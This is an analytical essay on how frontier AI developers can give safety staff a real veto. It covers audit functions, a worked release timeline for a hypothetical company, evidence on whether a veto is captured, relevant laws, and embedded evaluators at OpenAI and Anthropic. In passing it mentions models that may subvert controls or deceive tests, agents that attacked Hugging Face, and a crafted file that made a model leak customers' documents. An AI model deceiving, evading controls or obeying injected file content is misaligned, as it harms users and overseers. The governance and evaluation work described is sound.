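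Schuett thought companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety teams, because people on those teams rarely see risk management as their job. If he's right, Calder can't create a control function just by renaming its safety researchers. He found no high-quality studies showing that the three lines model reduces risk, and somewhat more support for internal audit alone. One small survey, of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, measured only perceived changes in risk. It found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units did.

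Schuett's follow-up, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, suggests that auditors could sit in on discussions of test results and challenge convenient interpretations, check whether the company follows its own safety framework, and take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that auditors slow things down, that senior managers can erode their independence through informal influence, and that few people know both auditing and AI. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thought auditors could have added weeks or months by finding flaws in it.

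In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) favor a chief auditor on staff who brings in outside specialists. Auditing release gates, escalation and overrides costs less than auditing a model, and the findings stay valid for longer. But such an audit can mislead, because a company may have sound procedures on paper and still leave problems unfixed. Equifax, an American credit bureau, had written risk registers and incident policies before its huge 2017 data breach but hadn't fixed known weaknesses.

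Internal audit is too slow to delay a release. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major model releases are about 110 days apart, so an annual audit would cover roughly three of them. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. An auditor can report months later that executives bypassed the safety head, which is useful if the board is willing to act.

Two proposals from autumn 2026 would bring in outsiders. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent assessors inside the company, a named senior employee who must answer their findings, and a route to the board for serious or unresolved concerns. It acknowledges that assessors take up staff time and may see trade secrets, and that employees may censor themselves in front of them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026)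 points out that developers also usually control the terms of outside assessments.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would give an independent team the power to stop a short, published list of actions, such as releasing a model above a set level of ability. All participating developers would pay into a fund for these teams, and the person with the power to stop an action wouldn't report to the chief executive. The list is the weak point, because a company could agree to it and then negotiate triggers so high that no model ever reaches them.

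### Splitting safety in two

Safety staff who work under the head of research see problems early, but their boss can settle their objections privately. Calder could get most of the benefit of both arrangements by dividing the work.

In one design, safety engineers would stay in research, where they train models to refuse dangerous requests, build filters and run daily tests. They would have no veto, so researchers would have less reason to hide unfinished results from them. A separate assurance team would report to the board committee and hold the veto. It would approve the pass marks, run its own tests and read the same logs as the engineers, but it wouldn't design the safeguards it judges.

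The split duplicates some testing, and it leaves the engineers in research exposed to pressure over their appraisals, so they would still need the protected route for dissent. The assurance team might also come to know less about how models work. Calder could rotate people between the two teams, with a rule that nobody reviews a model they helped to build.

### One release, day by day

Suppose Calder adopts the split design and plans to launch a model 30 days after research hands it over. The model passes the cyber misuse test if, with its safeguards on, skilled testers get real help with a break-in in no more than 2 percent of their attempts.

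| Day | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days before handover | Proposal and approval of the pass mark | Head of research, head of assurance |
| 1 | Handover of the model and its logs | Head of research |
| 12 | First result: 1 success in 100 attempts | Safety engineers |
| 15 | Conflicting result: 6 in 100 | Assurance team |
| 20 | Joint test: 8 in 200 | Both teams, with an outside grader |
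| 21 | Written hold | Head of assurance |
| 22 | Request for an override | Chief executive |
| 24 | Permission for a limited launch | Board committee |
| 30 | Launch to 200 customers | Head of product |
| 33 | Emergency fix | Duty engineer, assurance duty officer |
| 38 | Full tests of the fix | Assurance team |
| 42 | Repeat of the joint test: 2 in 200 | Both teams, with an outside grader |
| 44 | General release | Heads of research and assurance both sign |

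The head of research disputes the result from Day 15 because the assurance team tested an old version of the filter. The logs show he's right. Calder's rules cover this, so the two sides don't have to negotiate. They run 200 new attempts on the current version, and an outside grader marks them without knowing which team made each one. Eight succeed, or 4 percent. He replies that this could be bad luck, which is fair, since a model exactly at the 2 percent limit would produce eight or more successes about one time in 20. That doubt might be enough to release the model under default-launch, but it isn't under default-hold.

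The head of assurance puts her hold in writing and says that lifting it would require a better filter and a repeat of the joint test. The chief executive asks the committee to override her because a competitor has just released a similar model. The committee has 72 hours to answer, and the hold stays in place if it doesn't. She opposes any launch before the repeat test. The committee votes three to one to allow a launch to 200 vetted customers with the model's ability to run code switched off. Her objection, the chief executive's reasons and the votes go into the register before Day 30. She still has a veto because the executives couldn't override her on their own.

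At 2 a.m. on Day 33, a customer finds that a specially written file can make the model reveal other customers' documents. The duty engineer turns off file uploads within 20 minutes without asking permission, because anyone on duty may restrict a model. Turning uploads back on requires a second signature. Some customers can't work without uploads, so the repair can't wait for the full set of tests. The assurance duty officer runs a 90-minute set and signs at 8 a.m., but the approval lasts only seven days. If the full tests aren't finished by then, uploads are turned off again. An executive could abuse this procedure by calling ordinary updates emergencies, so the chief auditor counts how many updates are released this way.

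The repeat test on Day 42 passes with two successes in 200 attempts. That could also be luck, since a model with a true rate of 3 percent would have two or fewer successes about one time in 17. Calder could reduce that chance by running more attempts, but the test would take more days.

General release comes two weeks late. If a six-week delay costs Calder 1 percent of its $500 billion value, as in the earlier pay example, two weeks cost about $1.7 billion. An assurance team of 12 people at $1 million each would cost $12 million a year. Almost all the cost of an independent veto comes from the delay, so Calder has good reason to staff the team well enough to work quickly, even if that makes it more expensive.

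Reviews can also pile up. If Calder hands over a new model every 30 days and each takes 44 days to clear, the assurance team is always working on at least one, and often two. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for unresolved findings that carry over from one model to the next. They suggest developers publish how long each model took to build and to check, and decide in advance what must be finished before the next step.

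### False alarms, ignorance, rivals and blame

A good test can still produce many false alarms, because most models are sound. In the earlier example, ten of every 100 models had a serious flaw, and six weeks of testing found nine of them. If the same tests also wrongly flagged nine of the 90 sound models, the head of assurance would order 18 holds, half of them by mistake, and executives would soon stop believing her.

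She could repeat each failed test with a different method before ordering a hold. If the second test is independent of the first and has the same error rates, it would confirm about eight of the nine real flaws and only one of the nine false alarms, so about nine in ten holds would be correct. But Calder would also release almost one more flawed model in every 100, so she should skip the second test for flaws that could kill people.

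Some reviewers also won't know enough to judge what they are reviewing. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's safety staff attended the meetings and mostly agreed with engineers who knew more. Calder can hire better reviewers, pay them well and give them their own equipment, but researchers will usually understand a new model first. Default-hold reduces this problem, because a reviewer needs less expertise to show that a test is incomplete, or that she can't reproduce it, than to prove that a model is dangerous.

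Rivals who don't wait are a harder problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. A hold does less good if attackers can already get the same help from a competitor's model, but it does just as much good if the flaw is Calder's own, like the leaking documents. The committee should weigh this, as it did on Day 24. If the head of assurance had to consider competitors, discussions of test results would become discussions of market share, which executives know more about than she does.

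The last difficulty is blame. Researchers may take less care if they expect the assurance team to catch their mistakes, and after an accident they can point to its signature. The head of assurance may delay too many releases, because people will blame her for a disaster she approved but rarely for a useful product she delayed. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge each decision by the evidence available at the time, rather than by its outcome. Calder could also require the head of research to sign a written explanation of why he believes the model is safe before the assurance team gives its view, so that nobody needs to use the veto if he isn't willing to sign.

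## How can outsiders tell whether a veto is real?

Calder's safety head can now veto a release, a board committee appoints her, and each release stays on hold until she signs. An investor or a regulator can read all of this in a policy document, but to learn whether the veto works, they need to know how people at Calder behave when a launch is at stake. They can learn very little from the most obvious measure, the number of launches she has stopped.

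### Twenty launches without a stop

Suppose a working veto stops 5 percent of planned launches and a captured one, where executives control the safety head, stops 0.5 percent. A captured veto still stops some launches because the executives will occasionally agree with the safety head that a model is too dangerous.

Calder plans 20 launches and she stops none of them. With a working veto, the chance of that is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. With a captured veto it is $0.995^{20}$, or about 90 percent. Dividing one by the other shows how strongly the record favors capture:

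$$\frac{0.995^{20}}{0.95^{20}} \approx \frac{0.905}{0.358} \approx 2.5$$

An observer who first thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of capture at about 72 percent. That is reason to ask questions, but it is far from proof. The record would favor capture by 20 to 1 only after about 65 launches without a stop, which would take Calder more than five years at one a month.

If she stops two of the 20, the evidence is much stronger. Each stop is ten times as likely under a working veto, while each of the 18 other launches counts slightly the other way:

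$$\left(\frac{0.05}{0.005}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{0.95}{0.995}\right)^{18} \approx 100 \times 0.43 \approx 43$$

So two stops favor a working veto by about 43 to 1, but this assumes executives resist small delays as much as large ones, which they probably don't. Suppose Calder's executives have captured the safety head but let her win small delays, such as two days to finish a table, in another 4 percent of launches. The captured veto then stops 4.5 percent of launches, and two stops in 20 favor a working veto by only 1.1 to 1. The same doubt applies to the two formal delays in Zico Kolter's testimony, which Not For Private Gain quotes.

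The 5 percent figure is also a guess. If Calder's engineers expect a veto and fix most problems early, a working veto might stop only 1 percent of launches. Twenty launches without a stop would then favor capture by 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

### What would be more telling?

A written override shows that the safety head objected and that her objection reached someone who had to answer it. A few overrides with reasons are therefore a better sign than an empty register. Objections that disappear in the last week before a launch are a worse sign than either, because they suggest someone talked her out of them.

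The time between the last test and the launch is useful evidence because it's hard to fake and a company could publish it without revealing secrets. If Calder's testers usually finish on Friday and the product goes live on Monday, a bad result could have made a difference only if Calder was willing to delay the launch. An outsider can then ask whether Calder has ever delayed one.

A developer can disclose who has the power to dismiss its safety head in one sentence, and outsiders can learn from it without waiting for a rare event. OpenAI's published frameworks don't include this information. It covers only formal authority, so it's also worth asking what happened to the last person who objected to a launch.

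Confidential answers from safety staff may be the best evidence. Suppose an outsider asks 20 of Calder's safety staff whether they would expect to suffer for requesting a delay. Suppose also that 10 percent would say yes at a company with a working veto, and 40 percent at a captured one. If eight of the 20 say yes, the answers favor capture by about 500 to 1. That overstates the evidence, because colleagues hear the same stories, so their answers aren't independent. But even if the 20 answers count as only five independent ones, two of them yes, they favor capture by almost 5 to 1, about twice as strongly as 20 launches without a stop.

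The survey only works if staff trust the person asking. If Calder's personnel department ran it, the most frightened employees would be the most likely to answer no.

### What the law requires inside a company

Few companies would let a stranger run that survey, so outsiders depend largely on what the law makes a developer do or disclose.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest in prescribing how a company is structured. Signatories have to have an executive outside research and product who monitors severe risks, and they have to give the people responsible for those risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. They also have to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of signs of this include "setting incentives and affording sufficient independence of staff" who assess and reduce the risks, and anonymous surveys showing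 that staff are comfortable raising concerns, which is close to the test above. Since these are only examples, a signatory can probably comply without running a survey. If it does run one, it doesn't have to publish the answers. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they approach "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". Calder could comply by describing a process in which the chief executive decides alone. The law is more useful once a company has promised a stronger check, because the attorney general can then seek up to $1 million for each violation of that promise.

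New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. These reports could help outsiders identify launches or tests that someone should have stopped, but only after something has gone wrong.

Illinois has an audit law, and an audit can establish whether a company followed its own process, which is better than taking the company's word for it. But if Calder's process lets the head of product set the safety head's bonus, an audit limited to that process will check only whether he followed it when setting the bonus.

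California's legislature has also considered two bills on those who certify or audit AI developers. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers, which would have helped certified developers defend themselves against some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. Neither bill is mainly about who a safety head reports to, but a certifying body could require a particular reporting line as a condition of certification.

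Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord comes closer to addressing reporting lines than the state laws do, because a board committee could take over appointing the safety head and setting their pay. But a company could also set up a committee that meets twice a year and hears only from the chief executive. The accord is voluntary, and RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays a Reuters report, notes that it has no clear instructions on how to carry out the reviews.

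| Rule | Main duty | Does it reach the reporting line? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Allocate responsibility, resources and independence | Yes, for companies that sign |
| SB 53, California | Publish and follow a safety framework | No, only the published process |
| RAISE Act, New York | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | No, only the published process |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | At most through the committee, and voluntarily |
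| OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California | Give a board committee an approval right | The committee's powers, but not the safety head's line |

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Embedded assessors are outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months, with access to systems that it doesn't show the public. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four organizations.

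Their assignments are mostly about models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring, but the two sides haven't settled the scope. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, and ITPro reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

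Transluce has six weeks, starting in December, to judge how good OpenAI's tests are at detecting deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce's staff can read a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, apart from computing costs, equipment and desk space.

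All this could reveal a lot about whether OpenAI's tests work, but much less about whether anyone can act on the results. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The most relevant work may be a second assessment of about eight weeks, which OpenAI and Transluce intend to run in early 2027. It is supposed to cover how test results inform release decisions, so it would be a good opportunity to measure the time between the last test and the launch.

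The limits on talking to staff are a bigger problem. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. A tester whose manager had hidden a bad result therefore couldn't tell the assessors in confidence. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the assessors can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

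OpenAI can ask Apollo Research and Transluce to redact confidential information from their reports, but it can't ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavorable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in internal tests. However, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take concerns directly to the committee. That gives the committee information that OpenAI's managers can't edit, at least on this subject.

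### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. His former colleague Mikita Balesni recalled that he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked why they had to, given what Altman had already promised. Both men have a dispute with OpenAI, but they also dealt with outside evaluators there.

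Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve individual assessors and sets different terms for each group. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright. It also reports that outside researchers in the Hugging Face investigation got six days on site in total, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. The researchers acknowledged that those agents had much worse judgment than human researchers.

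OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Some of its caution is reasonable, since an assessor could carry trade secrets to a competitor, and screening people for security and conflicts of interest is normal. OpenAI also let Transluce publish the refusals, though it didn't have to.

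Still, the critics are right that this isn't employee-like access, as Transluce itself writes. The lack of standards doesn't explain the difference, because Anthropic had none to follow when it gave METR considerably more access a month earlier.

### How Anthropic's program compares

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The table compares their terms with those at OpenAI.

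| | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models subvert controls | Quality of alignment tests | Risks, incidents and company practices |
| Contact with staff | Approved staff, others through OpenAI | Researchers who can provide context | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| What the company can withhold | Material it cites security, trade secrets or technical reasons for | Anything beyond the agreed access | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture |
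| Limits on publication | Redactions, and rules on what staff reveal | Redactions, and nothing on internal-only models | Narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |

METR is much better placed to judge whether a veto works, because its remit covers Anthropic's practices as well as its models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has encouraged staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, though this is not quite a promise of confidentiality. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

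Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently at the largest banks. The comparison is helpful, but it makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is. A bank can't choose its inspectors or send them home, whereas Anthropic chose METR and decides who else gets in. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, would rather have the program than not, but argues that six people can't audit a company like this because they would spend most of their time trying to keep up with the documents.

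Anthropic has stricter terms for other evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier get more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval. Anthropic may move SecureBio to a higher tier after the review, so SecureBio has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

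Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work. If Accenture builds a large business around evaluating Anthropic, it will have a lot to lose from an unwelcome report.

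Both companies offered their terms only after a dispute. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, said that both were seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October, although their leaders had endorsed editorial independence the month before. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential material, not approve whole reports. OpenAI's published principles for assessors include giving companies time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That delay is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but companies don't need it for findings about who overruled whom.

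### Grading companies from public evidence

Outsiders without access to a company can still grade it on what it discloses. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an index in which outside experts give companies American school grades, from A+ to F. Its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The grades predate OpenAI's reorganization and the Hugging Face attack.

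The index is useful for comparing policies and gives companies a reason to publish more. For example, it credited OpenAI for being the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy. But a single grade can hide a weakness in governance, which is the subject that matters here. If Calder received an A in five subjects and an F in governance, a simple average would be 3.3 points, or a B+.

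Companies also provide some of the evidence. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested early versions of its o3 model. Readers can learn from this who tested the model, but not whether OpenAI would have waited if one of the testers had asked it to. Researchers could ask in a future survey for the dates of the last test and the launch.

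### Can government testers be captured?

Government testers don't depend on a developer for their pay, but they may still face some of these problems, because their bosses may have their own reasons to want a launch.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the US Commerce Department, tests new AI models. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, cites two anonymous former officials as saying that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In a company, this would be a dotted reporting line to someone more powerful than the official boss.

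Critics worry that the White House could alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. It needs the money, since it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The same argument comes up inside companies, where a safety team close to the chief executive may have more influence and less independence.

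There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but the center shows several of the warning signs an outsider would look for in a company. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing its test reports, and Congress began asking why in August. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

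Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Such a body could write the missing rules on access and publication faster than a legislature. But if the three companies appoint its leaders and fund it, it will have the same conflict of interest as a safety head who reports to the head of product.
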